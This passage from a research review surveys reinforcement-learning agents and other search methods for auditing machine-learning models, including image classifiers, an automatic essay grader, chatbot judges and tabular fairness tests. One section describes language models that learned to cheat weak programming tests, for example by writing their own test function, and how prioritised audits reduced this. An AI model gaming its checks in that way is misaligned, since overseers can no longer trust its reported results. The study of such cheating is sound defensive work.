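Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the reward rises from 70 to 80. The researchers report that the agent learned similar policies with both rewards, and conclude that CLIP is an effective stand-in for people.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the reported measure doesn't compare the two rewards picture by picture. The appendix gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.0011 between their distributions. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must move to match the values in the other. If people gave three pictures 20, 50 and 80, and the automatic score gave them 80, 50 and 20, the distance would be zero because both sets contain the same values. Yet agents trained on the two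 rewards would look for opposite kinds of picture.

It is also unclear whether 0.0011 is small. Sagar and colleagues use the same measure to show how far repairing a model shifted its failures, and they report 0.00134 for Stable Diffusion and 0.00089 for BART, a text-summarising model. If the scales are the same and 0.00089 is a real shift, 0.0011 can't be a close match.

The agent's reward uses CLIP to measure how badly a picture fits its prompt, but the agent's prompts don't mention gender or race. A picture of a man fits "a unique scientist" as well as a picture of a woman does, so the reward doesn't directly measure whether the model draws too many men. CLIP may still be a reasonable substitute for human quality ratings. An auditor could check this by scoring 100 pictures with CLIP and with human raters, then comparing the rankings.

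### One to four preferences after the search

Once training ends, a person chooses which failures to repair. Sagar and colleagues first convert the agent's Q-values into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The sum covers every action b that the agent could take in state s. The agent gives a high probability to actions that it predicts will cause failures. A three-dimensional plot shows each action as a point, whose colour shows the average probability and whose size shows how consistent that probability is. The person can select a point, look at sample failures and decide whether they matter. For example, a car's object detector may fail equally often in snow and in rain. If the car will drive only in a tropical city, the person can ignore the failures in snow and have developers fix those in rain.

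One preference from a person can cover hundreds of similar failures, which is why so few are enough. But the person relies on the agent's map of the failures, and an action's position on that map is unreliable if the agent rarely tried it. If the scores during training rewarded the wrong pictures, four preferences at the end won't correct the map.

To repair Stable Diffusion, the researchers retrained it on pictures from another generator, DALL·E 3, using prompts that asked for both men and women. The ratio of men to women in its pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to 54%. The number of pictures in which people couldn't tell the person's gender fell by 43%. The most prominent failure had been artists in research centers, and after the retraining it was scientists in corporate offices. The person giving feedback can accept that result or give one more preference to get another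 repair.

### Twenty phrases that exposed a flawed grader

Condor and Pardos used far less human feedback during the search by designing the allowed edits more carefully. Their target model grades short answers to a school science question about how the pitch of a tapped glass changes when the glass is full of water. Experts rated the dataset's 1,313 answers from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric. The grader was trained on 781 human ratings and agreed well with people on held-out answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

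The agent starts with a student's answer and can make up to eight revisions. It can add a phrase at the beginning or the end, or delete a fifth of the text. The reward for each revision is:

R = 3 × (new expected grade − old expected grade) − 1

The expected grade is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the grader's probability for each. A revision that raises the expected grade by half a point earns a reward of 0.5, and one that raises it by less than a third of a point loses reward.

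This reward pays for high grades, not for failures. If the agent adds a correct explanation, the grade ought to rise. Condor and Pardos therefore ran three experiments with different phrases:

- ten helpful phrases from the rubric, such as "water is more dense"
- ten unhelpful phrases that use scientific words but shouldn't raise the grade, such as "sound is more dense"
- all 20 phrases

They trained the agent ten times in each experiment and analysed the 5% of revision sequences with the highest total rewards, about 9,100 per experiment.

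| Allowed phrases | Average revisions | Sequences that repeat a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.4 | 26% |
| Unhelpful | 3.1 | 87% |
| All | 3.5 | 24% |

The agent still reached high grades when it had only unhelpful phrases to add. In 84% of its revisions it added "sound is more dense", which the rubric lists as a typical misunderstanding. Repeating a phrase also seemed to raise grades, although repetition shows no extra understanding. One answer reached a high grade with "i dont know" in the middle of four added phrases, two of them identical.

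When the agent could use all 20 phrases, "sound is more dense" made up only about 9.5% of its revisions. Removing the correct phrases made this flaw about nine times as prominent. None of the remaining phrases should have raised the grade, so ten judgements made in advance had turned an ordinary reward for high grades into a reward for finding failures.

The three experiments involved up to 2.25 million revisions. Grading them all by hand at ten seconds each would have taken about 6,250 hours. Condor and Pardos instead looked for general patterns in the best sequences and compared them with the rubric. Because they didn't check every answer, the audit shows how students could exploit the grader but not how many of the high grades were wrong. It also covers only one question and one grader, and they acknowledge that other unhelpful phrases might have revealed more.

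### How well model judges agree with people

Where rules can't settle the answer, an auditor may use another AI model as the judge. In *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*, the language model GPT-4o took over writing the prompts and scoring the pictures. It broadened the search, using 1,310 different words in its prompts compared with 61 in the 21 handwritten templates. The case for its scoring is weaker, because GPT-4o scores how inaccurately a picture shows its prompt and so can overlook bias for the same reason as CLIP, although the paper argues that a model trained on so much data should be reliable and balanced.

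Measured agreement between model judges and people varies widely. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues with questions about photographs, a model judge agreed with people on 75% of a sample. Lin and colleagues had three newer models and one expert judge whether each of 60 tests of an airline chatbot was valid, given the airline's written policy. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the expert on 85.0% of the tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 66.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 on 65.0%. The expert was one of the researchers, and a second expert might have disagreed with some of the labels.

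Agreement looked much better when the models decided whether the chatbot had followed the policy in a test. All three agreed with the expert on 99.4% of cases, but almost all of these were easy passes. The sample contained all seven conversations that an automatic judge had failed and 30 of the 310 that it had passed, and the 99.4% figure weights those 30 to represent all 310. The models agreed with the expert on only five of the seven failures, which matter most to an audit.

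All three models made the same two mistakes, so an auditor who sent a person only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed both. The random sample of 30 passes contained no errors, but there would still be about a 5% chance of that result if the judge had wrongly passed 28 of the 310 conversations.

The automatic judge's accuracy also depends on the quality of the tests. Across four kinds of chatbot, the expert reviewed all 33 valid tests that the judge had marked as failures on the original chatbots. The expert confirmed a fault in 12 of 15 tests from AdaT², but in only 6 of 18 from an earlier method, AgentEval, even though the same model judged both. More of AgentEval's tests checked for behaviour that the chatbot's instructions didn't require. The expert knew which method had produced each test, which may have influenced the expert's decisions.

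An auditor could also train a judge for the task, but *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* points out that such a judge needs many failing examples. The auditor has few before the search begins.

### What an agent learns from a flawed judge

When failures are rare, even a judge that is nearly always right can produce a large share of false reports. Suppose the target model fails 10 of 1,000 valid tests. If the judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, it adds about 10 false alarms, so about half of the reported failures are false.

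Training an agent on these verdicts makes this worse, because the agent can learn to produce tests that the judge gets wrong, just as it can with a learned validator. If an odd phrasing reliably causes wrong verdicts, the agent can use it on every input. The judge's 1% error rate on ordinary tests is then a poor estimate of its error rate on the agent's tests.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) summarises experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained language models against an automatic substitute for human preferences. Once training had moved a model far enough from its starting point, its automatic scores stayed high while people's ratings of it fell.

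Lin and colleagues' method, AdaT², uses a bandit to choose how to transform a test and gives it the highest reward when the chatbot passes. They reason that a failed test may reflect a fault in the chatbot, a defect in the test or a mistake by the judge, so a pass is better evidence that the test is valid. The drawback is that the bandit receives no reward for exposing a real fault. Even so, the transformed tests revealed 10 of the 12 confirmed faults. Because this reward doesn't keep the search varied, AdaT² also favours policy conditions unlike those it has already tested.

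Some designs compare several models instead of relying on one judge. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains an agent to find questions and images on which a target model disagrees with a group of others, so the agent also earns a reward when the target is right and the others are wrong. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) has a group of model judges check the label of each failure before a bandit selects which kinds of failure to use for retraining. This check can remove many bad labels, but not errors that all the judges share.

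### Where a limited number of checks does most good

Auditors can use an easy-to-run judge for most rewards and a better one for a few. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate those few checks. They trained language models on programming and arithmetic problems using a weak test. The models had already learned to cheat this test in about a quarter of their answers. For example, a model could write its own test function, which the grader then ran. A stronger test could detect the cheating but was impractical to run on every answer.

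The training method compares a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It therefore reinforces an undetected cheat most when few other answers pass. In a group of 16, the cheat gets a boost of 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass, 0.97 if eight answers pass in total and 0.25 if 15 pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. On the programming problems, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52% and used about twice as many checks.

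The penalty mattered as much as the choice of group. An ordinary failed answer received a reward of 0.5, and a passing one received 3.5. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, lowering their rewards to 0.5 makes all the rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues instead gave detected cheats −2.5, as far below 0.5 as a pass is above it, so the model learned to avoid cheating.

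An audit agent could use the same idea. A person would first check reported failures where similar attempts had earned no reward, because rewarding those changes the agent's behaviour most. The agent would then be penalized more for a false alarm than for an ordinary unsuccessful test. Nobody has tested this with human checkers, who are slower and less consistent than the strong test in these experiments. It might also require many human checks. On the arithmetic problems, the method needed 28% as many checks as a full audit and came within about two percentage points of its accuracy. Each run produced 10,240 answers, so if half of them passed the weak test, a person would still have to make about 1,400 checks.

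### Images and tables in one study

No known study trains an agent to generate test cases with a small, stated amount of human feedback and reports results on both images and tables. The closest work, by Sagar and colleagues, covers only images and text.

A study of both images and tables would probably need people at different points for each. People can usefully score images during training because they can judge most photographs within seconds, but their scores for individual loan records would be little more than guesses. For tables, people can contribute more before training, by writing rules, and after the search, when the lender has to decide which broken rules to fix first.

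## Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient targets for audit agents because researchers can download trained models and large sets of labelled photographs. Four groups have run the main experiments, but their success rates can't be compared directly because the groups count queries differently and use different baselines.

| Study | Target models | What the agent changes | Compared with |
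|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet34 | Nine lighting and camera settings | Bayesian optimisation |
| Sagar and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 Large | Rotation, darkness and saturation | Random search and simple rules |
| Sarkar and colleagues | ResNet-50, Inception-V3, VGG-16 | Noise or other distortion in tiny squares | Square Attack and other attacks |
| Domico and colleagues | ResNet50, VGG16, ViT-B/16 | Five colour values at a time | Square Attack and other attacks |

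### Searching for the worst view of an object

Shu and colleagues trained two classifiers on computer-rendered images of objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 51,190 3D models in 55 classes. In their system, which they call an adversarial examiner, an agent then searched for lighting and camera settings that made a classifier fail to recognise an object. The agent's policy is an LSTM, a neural network that handles sequences.

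The agent was compared with Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how well the classifier will do at every possible setting and how uncertain each estimate is. It queries the setting that looks most damaging after allowing for uncertainty, then updates its estimates. The table gives the classifier's average probability for the correct class, so lower figures mean a more successful search.

| Target model | Search method | Start | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | 500 iterations |
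|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |

After 100 iterations the agent had found almost nothing, while Bayesian optimisation had already made clear progress. By 500 iterations the agent was far ahead. In a separate run on ResNet34, Bayesian optimisation still led after 200 iterations (50% against 64%), so the agent overtook it between 200 and 300.

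However, the agent probably makes 32 times as many queries per iteration as Bayesian optimisation. Shu and colleagues give a batch size of 32, and their update formula averages the reward over a batch. If each iteration is one update, 500 iterations take 16,000 pictures per object, while Bayesian optimisation takes about 502. If the agent instead draws one picture per iteration and updates after every 32, it makes only 15 updates. The learning rate is 0.001, so each update moves a weight in the network by roughly 0.001. Fifteen such updates could hardly turn a policy that does nothing into one that cuts the correct class from 64% to 2%.

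Bayesian optimisation did much better than the agent with few queries. It brought AlexNet down to 44% with about 100 pictures, while the agent had probably used 3,200 by its hundredth iteration. The agent also starts from scratch on every object, so all 55 objects would take it 880,000 pictures, compared with about 27,600 for Bayesian optimisation. But Bayesian optimisation slows down as its record of past results grows, so an auditor can't simply leave it running for 16,000 queries.

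The scoring may favour the agent too. The procedure in the paper returns the classifier's result on the last scene tried, even if the classifier did worse on an earlier one. A trained policy keeps returning to scenes where the classifier does badly, but Bayesian optimisation goes on testing settings whose results are uncertain. Its last scene may therefore be milder than the worst it found, which is the one an auditor would keep. The comparison also leaves out random search. The starting figures are averages over random scenes, whereas an auditor could draw 16,000 of them and keep the most damaging.

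The researchers tested one object per class, choosing the one that the classifier recognised most confidently. The fall to 2% is more striking because even these easiest objects had very bad views. The experiment doesn't show whether other objects in the same class fail in those views. Some of the failures may also be invalid. Barrels and bowls were among the most vulnerable classes because both look like a plain round shape from below, and a person might not be able to tell them apart.

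Shu and colleagues also tested whether the agent could find a weakness they had planted. They trained ResNet34 only on views within 30 degrees of the horizontal, then let the agent move the camera anywhere from directly below the object to directly above it. For a can, the failures fell into two large groups, views from the top and views from the bottom, which matched the planted weakness. The test was easy, though, because a random search would have chosen an angle outside the training range two times out of three.

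In another check, two agents that picked the settings in different orders found the same weaknesses in the classifier's handling of a lamp. This suggests that the order doesn't matter much and that training a second agent on the same object will reveal few new failures.

### Trying 125 alterations of a photograph

Sagar and colleagues build the 125 allowed alterations from steps of 5 degrees in rotation, 0.1 in darkness and 0.05 in saturation. An auditor who finds a troublesome area in this broad search can then explore around it in the fine-grained mode.

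The table shows the number of failures reported for each method. As a check, the second column gives each model's error rate on unaltered photographs multiplied by 1,000, the number of steps in the paper's timing comparison.

| Target model | Errors expected in 1,000 unaltered photographs | Random search | Best other rival | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 435 | 33 | 44 | 499 |
| ResNet50 | 191 | 22 | 22 | 153 |
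| EfficientNetV2 Large | 142 | 13 | 22 | 109 |

The agent's counts are 7 to 15 times those of random search, but the paper doesn't define what it counts. If the figures cover 1,000 steps, they can't include all wrong outputs, because AlexNet would mislabel about 435 of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and random search has a count of only 33. Perhaps the count covers only failures under the most damaging alteration. In that case, the agent's count of 499, compared with 33 for random search, mainly shows that the agent kept choosing the same alteration.

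The baselines were also weak because none of them learns which alterations cause failures. The "greedy" baseline becomes more likely to pick an image class after a failure in that class. The "threshold" baseline stays with one class until the target model classifies five images in a row correctly. A simple bandit that keeps a running failure rate for each of the 125 alterations would be a better baseline.

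An auditor may not need an agent for a list of alterations this short. Applying every alteration to 1,000 photographs takes 125,000 queries and estimates each alteration's failure rate to within about three percentage points. At the speed that Sagar and colleagues report for random search, this would take 53 minutes for ResNet50 and ten hours for EfficientNet. The auditor would then have a failure rate for every alteration, including those that an agent would have tested little or not at all.

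A policy can improve on that table only if the worst alteration differs from one photograph to another. The agent sees the photograph before it acts, so it could learn, for instance, to darken pictures of black cats and rotate pictures of bottles. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare it with applying the single worst alteration to every photograph, a baseline the paper doesn't include.

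The case for an agent is stronger when the list of alterations is long. Sagar and colleagues also ran their agent with 15,625 alterations, for which the same table would take 15.6 million queries, or more than four days for ResNet50. They show that the agent's running time grows less than exponentially with the number of alterations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether the agent still finds the worst alterations.

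They also tried Bayesian optimisation and report that it tends to get stuck near one local solution. This fits the results on ShapeNet objects, where it improved quickly and then slowed down. It also works less well when the choices have no natural order, as with words in a sentence. It works better with rotation angles, because similar angles usually give similar results.

To repair the classifiers, Sagar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each. The agent then found fewer failures. The change was smallest for EfficientNet, which had the fewest failures to begin with. EfficientNet failed less often under the alteration that the researchers had targeted, but smaller peaks in failures appeared at other alterations. For AlexNet, however, the agent's total reward rose after the repair. The researchers attribute this to AlexNet having faults throughout the range of alterations, so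 that fixing one area does little for the model as a whole.

They also tested a classifier after adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images with noise calculated to fool it. The training made the classifier more resistant to small alterations, but it still failed under large ones, including a combination close to the maximum on all three properties. A model can therefore withstand calculated noise and still misclassify a tilted, dark photograph. This matters for the next two groups of experiments, whose agents mostly add noise.

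### Placing noise on the most sensitive squares

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called RLAB. It divides a photograph into squares of two pixels by two and repeats these steps:

1. It measures how much noise in each square would lower the target model's probability for the correct label, and ranks the squares.
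2. The agent, a variant of a deep Q-network, chooses a number N.
3. The system adds noise to the N + 1 most sensitive squares and removes it from N squares where earlier noise now has the least effect.
4. It stops when the target model gives a wrong label or the search reaches a limit of 3,500.

Finally, a clean-up stage removes any noise that the failure doesn't depend on. Because the agent can undo earlier choices, it doesn't have to plan far ahead.

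Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of the ImageNet validation photographs for training and tested on the rest. RLAB fooled all three target models on every test image. They report these average numbers of queries, where CG-Attack is a method that carries over information from substitute models:

| Target model | RLAB | Square Attack | CG-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 169 | 401 | 210 |
| Inception-V3 | 132 | 352 | 139 |
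| VGG-16 | 98 | 142 | 77 |

RLAB's figures almost certainly count steps instead of queries. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 12,544 of these squares, and measuring the effect of noise in each one takes a separate run of the classifier. A single scan would therefore use more than three times the limit of 3,500. In a later paper, Sarkar and colleagues describe the scan as a one-shot operation because a graphics processor can handle the altered copies in parallel, but the classifier still has to run on every copy.

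If every step includes a full scan, 169 steps take about 2.1 million queries, compared with 401 for Square Attack. That may not matter to an auditor with a copy of the model and a powerful computer, but an outside auditor with a cap on queries couldn't use the method in this form.

Larger squares shorten the scan but make the changes to the image more visible. With squares of 32 by 32 pixels, there are only 49 to test, so the reported average of 114 steps would take about 5,600 queries. The average distortion, measured as L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values), rises from 2.48 to 63.45.

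The scan also determines where the noise could go, so the agent chooses only how many squares to change. The published comparisons are with entirely different attacks, so they don't isolate what the learning contributes. Researchers could test this by running the same scan with a fixed rule, such as always changing the top four squares.

Sarkar and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise resembles naturally occurring distortion, unlike the coloured squares of Square Attack. Their later version of RLAB can also blur small squares of the image, change their brightness or blank out some of their pixels ("dead pixels"). With each distortion, it fooled ResNet-50 on every image, in an average of 201 steps for blur, 266 for brightness and 75 for dead pixels. All three can occur in real photographs, but a camera doesn't confine blur to the tiny squares where it most harms a classifier, so these failures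 remain partly artificial.

Retraining provides better evidence of practical value. Sarkar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on RLAB's altered images, then tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The model's error rate was 6 percentage points higher on the corrupted images than on clean photographs, compared with 13 points higher after training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each photograph. The comparison did not include a model trained on randomly placed noise, so the benefit may come mostly from noise in general rather than from the agent.

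The retrained models were also tested with other attacks. Square Attack fooled a model trained on RLAB's images 51.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a model trained on images from SimBA, which changes an image in random directions. That difference of 4.2 percentage points is a small gain for so many runs of the classifier.

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues applied the approach to video and electrocardiograms in *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal* (2024). They report success on every input in most cases, but give few figures. They also use the location of the distortion to explain the classifier's output, because the agent tends to alter the parts of an input that the classifier relies on. This could help someone auditing a chest X-ray classifier. If noise on a chest drain changes the output more than noise on the lung, the classifier may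 be detecting the treatment instead of the disease.

### Measuring what the agent learned

An attack can succeed because its edits are well designed, even if its agent has learned nothing. In the first version of their study (March 2025), Domico and colleagues compared trained agents with untrained ones to separate the effect of learning from that of the edit design. The agents attacked a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. One type had a fixed limit on distortion, and the other lost reward for distortion.

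| Type of agent | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Success rate | 59.1% | 75.0% |
| Fixed limit | Median queries per success | 1,001 | 554 |
| Penalty for distortion | Success rate | 60.7% | 86.6% |
| Penalty for distortion | Median queries per success | 961 | 608 |

An untrained agent picks its edits at random, but the system throws away any edit that doesn't help. This is effectively a random search, and it fooled the classifier on about 60% of images. Training the agent raised that success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points and cut the median number of queries by 37% to 45%. Of the image classifier experiments described here, this one isolates the effect of learning most clearly.

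The revised version replaces these results with smaller gains over the course of training, at most 13.2% in success rate and 16.9% in queries, compared with averages of 19.4% and 53.2% in the first version. The revised agents make larger edits than the earlier ones, which changed three colour values by at most 0.01 each. Larger edits probably help random choices succeed sooner, which leaves less for training to improve. This explanation is only a guess, because the researchers also changed other parts of the set-up.

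The revised version's best result against Square Attack came with about 40% more distortion, an average of 0.42 compared with 0.30, and more distortion ought to fool a classifier more often.

These figures exclude the queries used in training. In the first version, the agent made about 131,000 queries between policy updates (4,096 steps in each of 32 parallel searches). Training used 5,000 images at roughly 1,000 queries each, or about five million queries in total. Domico and colleagues point out that an attacker could train on a substitute model instead. An auditor could do the same, but would then have to check that the policy still works on the real target.

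### Random and evolutionary search

Square Attack is a random search that changes square patches of an image and keeps a change only if it raises the target model's loss. Its strong results show that a search can do well with well-chosen edits and no learning. Beating random changes to single pixels is therefore a fairly weak test of an agent, and an auditor should give random search the same edits, validity limits and number of queries as the agent.

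GenAttack, an evolutionary method, did far better on handwritten digits than the reinforcement-learning agent of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues. This report covers no other direct comparison of the two approaches on a classifier.

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* reports the opposite result in tests of driving systems, where its agent found significantly more violations than random search or two methods that search for many kinds of violation at once. Those two methods must set a test's length beforehand and can't decide each change as the drive unfolds. An agent testing a classifier would not have this advantage over them.

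Even in driving, Giamattei and colleagues could not replicate the advantage over random testing until they redesigned the agent. They conclude that the agent has to fit the states and actions of the particular problem. A failed replication is therefore hard to interpret, since the agent may have been poorly designed. Nor can an auditor assume that an agent built for one model will do well on another.

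### Ranking existing images by uncertainty

Some auditors already have many unlabelled images and can afford to label only a few. They can rank the images by how unsure the target model is and label those at the top. DeepGini, a widely used method, scores each image with this formula:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for label i. G is 0.5 if the model gives two labels 50% each, and about 0.02 if it gives one label 99% and another 1%. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) cites earlier work in which DeepGini detected errors more efficiently than random selection. It also beat selection by coverage, which favours inputs that activate parts of the network other tests have missed.

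The method needs one query per image and no training. The ShapeNet agent probably used 16,000 pictures on a single object. With the same number of queries, an auditor could rank 16,000 photographs and label the top 200. The photographs are real, so validity is much less of a problem. But the ranking can't reveal failures on kinds of image missing from the collection, and it puts confident errors near the bottom.

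DeepGini also requires the model's probabilities. Rahman and Eisty designed an alternative for models that return only a label. They train a second model to imitate the target, focusing on inputs where the two disagree. They then make many slightly damaged copies of the second model, for example by adding random noise to its weights. If many of the damaged copies give an image a different label, the image is probably close to a boundary between labels, so the target may well get it wrong.

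The method stops testing an image as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves computing. For example, if the classifier gives 90 damaged copies the same label as the original, testing ten more would add little. In the reported experiments, this ranking found errors faster than eight other methods on several datasets and models. Existing attack methods had already altered the images used, so the method chooses among generated test cases and doesn't replace the generator.

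*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes a common way to combine ranking and generation, in which a tester first selects a small set of promising inputs and then generates new ones from them. An audit agent could likewise start from the images on which the target model is least certain. This would probably save queries, but it would also steer the agent away from errors the model makes with high confidence. Starting some searches from confidently classified images would reduce that risk.

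No known study compares a reinforcement-learning agent with uncertainty ranking given the same number of human labels, but the available results give some idea of what to try first.

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred queries per object and a few numerical settings | Bayesian optimisation | It made progress on ShapeNet objects within 100 queries |
| A short list of alterations and no tight cap on queries | Every alteration on a sample of images | It gives a failure rate for each alteration |
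| A few images and small changes to pixels | Square Attack | It needs no training |
| Many unlabelled images and few labels | Uncertainty ranking | It needs one query per image |
| Thousands of similar images and a target model that won't change | Reinforcement learning, with random search as a check | Savings on later images may repay the training |

Reinforcement learning also did best on ShapeNet objects when it used thousands of queries per object. An auditor could run that many queries for a handful of objects, but would first want to know what random search finds with the same number.

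### Newer target models

Most of these experiments used old classifiers. AlexNet dates from 2012, and VGG-16, Inception-V3 and the ResNets appeared over the next few years. EfficientNetV2, from 2021, is the newest of the main targets. Higher accuracy leaves fewer failures to find, so an agent that does well on AlexNet may go far longer without a reward on a current model. Sagar and colleagues report counts that fit this pattern, falling from 499 for AlexNet to 109 for EfficientNet, although it isn't clear exactly what was counted.

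Domico and colleagues provide the only test here on a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Many current vision models use this design. On ViT-B/16, the transformer they tested, their agents did about as well as Square Attack or worse, so they lacked the advantage they had on some older networks.

The ShapeNet and ImageNet audits also lack independent replications, and no known study has repeated them on current classifiers. Sarkar and colleagues have published several versions of RLAB, but the results differ even for the same target model and type of noise. The average distortion for ResNet-50 is 4.01 in one paper and 2.48 in the later one. In the closest recent work, Jain and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can still find failures in newer vision systems, although their agent's test cases are questions about photographs.

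## Evidence from tabular classifiers

Lenders and insurers mostly use tables, where each row describes a person and each column holds one named feature. Researchers have tested reinforcement learning much less on tables than on images. Most of the strong tabular results come from other search methods. Researchers built nearly all the tabular agents to explain decisions or advise applicants rather than to find failures.

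### What changes when the input is a row

The colour values in an image are all numbers on the same scale, but the columns of a loan record hold different types of data. Income can take almost any value, the number of dependants is a whole number, and housing is a category such as "renter" or "owner". Adding 0.05 makes sense for a colour value but not for a category.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for a realistic row into four types:

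- Immutability: some columns can't change, such as date of birth.
- Boundaries: a value must stay between a lower and an upper limit.
- Type: a column holds continuous numbers, whole numbers or categories.
- Feature relationships: some columns depend on others. For example, the debt-to-income ratio must equal debt divided by income.

Their rule language includes "and" and "or", so it can also express logical links. For example, the rule that an applicant without a car loan can't have car payments becomes "the applicant has a car loan, or the payment is zero".

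People can usually see whether an edit has changed the object in a photograph. But Itzhakev and colleagues point out that judging an altered row of a table takes knowledge of the field. Few people could say, for example, whether raising an applicant's debt from 8,000 to 12,000 should turn an approval into a refusal. The size of the edit is also a poor guide, because common distance measures make sense only when every column is numeric and on the same scale.

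### Blocking edits that break the rules

An auditor can enforce many of these rules by limiting what the agent can do, which is safer than penalising invalid records afterwards. In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026) give their agent two actions per column, one that raises the value and one that lowers it. They remove both actions if the column can't change, and one if it can move in only one direction. For a loan record with 20 columns, fixing two columns and letting age only rise would reduce the number of actions from 40 to 35. The fixed columns stay in the state because they may help the agent choose good edits to other columns.

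Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, make the limits part of the agent's input and vary them at random during training, so an auditor could freeze another column without training a new agent. Before querying the target model, their software also moves any out-of-range number back to the limit and allows only permitted categories. *PAR* (2026), a method for advising refused applicants, blocks changes that break one-way or causal rules. For example, a causal rule might require an applicant who gains a degree to also get older.

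When one column is calculated exactly from others, Simonetto and colleagues use a repair step that recalculates it after every edit. If an applicant owes 10,500 and the agent raises the income from 42,000 to 48,000, the repair step changes the debt-to-income ratio from 0.25 to about 0.22. Repairing only at the end would be riskier because the search could get stuck among impossible records.

The size of each action matters too. Saleem and colleagues number the categories and let the agent move up or down by one, so it must pass through two other categories to get from 0 to 3, even if the order is arbitrary. Most numerical edits in their credit-risk and income data would also be slow, because each one moves a value by 1% of its range. Raising an income by half its range takes 50 steps and therefore 50 queries. An audit agent would do better if it had several step sizes and could pick a category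 directly.

### When a changed decision is a failure

A search on tabular data can be used to find wrong decisions, unequal treatment or counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that flip the model's decision. Lenders can use a counterfactual to explain a refusal, for example by telling an applicant that an income of 48,000 would have been enough.

Suppose one applicant is a woman who earns 42,000 a year, and a second differs from her only in one attribute and any columns that must change with it.

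| Second applicant | Decision on the first | Decision on the second | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | Refused | Approved | Unequal treatment by sex |
| A woman who earns 48,000 | Refused | Approved | A counterfactual, but no failure |
| A woman who earns 48,000 | Approved | Refused | A broken rule about income |

None of these pairs shows whether a particular decision was correct. To judge that, the auditor needs to know the outcome, such as whether the applicant repaid, which a lender usually doesn't learn about people it refused.

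A flip is a failure only if it breaks a stated requirement. Any classifier that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary between the two, so a thorough search will always find flips. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) describes a method for finding this boundary by collecting pairs of inputs that are at most a chosen distance apart but receive different labels. Zhu and Bayley tried it on 48 models trained on three real datasets. The pairs show a tester where the boundary lies, but the tester still has to judge whether it is in the right place.

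The purpose of the search also determines which columns may change. An agent that advises applicants must not change sex or race, because nobody can act on such advice, while a discrimination test has to change exactly those columns. Advice must also be achievable by the person who receives it, whereas a test record only has to describe someone who could exist. One counterfactual from Samoilescu and colleagues turns a white-collar worker with a master's degree into a service worker who dropped out of school. That would be absurd advice, but the new record describes a possible person. The model predicts a lower income for this person, which isn't a failure.

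### Aequitas and the search for unequal treatment

Individual discrimination means that a model treats two people differently although they differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race. A tester can write this as:

|f(x) − f(x′)| > γ

Here x and x′ are the two records, f is the target model and γ is the largest difference the tester will accept. The rule works like a metamorphic relation, so it needs no labels.

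*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced the search tool Aequitas. It first draws records at random from all possible combinations of values, runs the model on each record with every value of the protected attribute, and keeps the records whose decision changes. It then searches near these records by raising or lowering one other column by 1 and repeating the test. The most advanced version becomes more likely to choose columns and directions that have worked before. This resembles a simple bandit, but Aequitas isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, and its choice of edit doesn't depend on the current record.

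Udeshi and colleagues trained six classifiers on about 32,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Gender was the protected attribute. The table shows the share of generated inputs that revealed discrimination. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap.

| Target model | Random testing | Most advanced Aequitas |
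|---|---|---|
| SVM designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Forest and tree combined | 8.23% | 37.90% |

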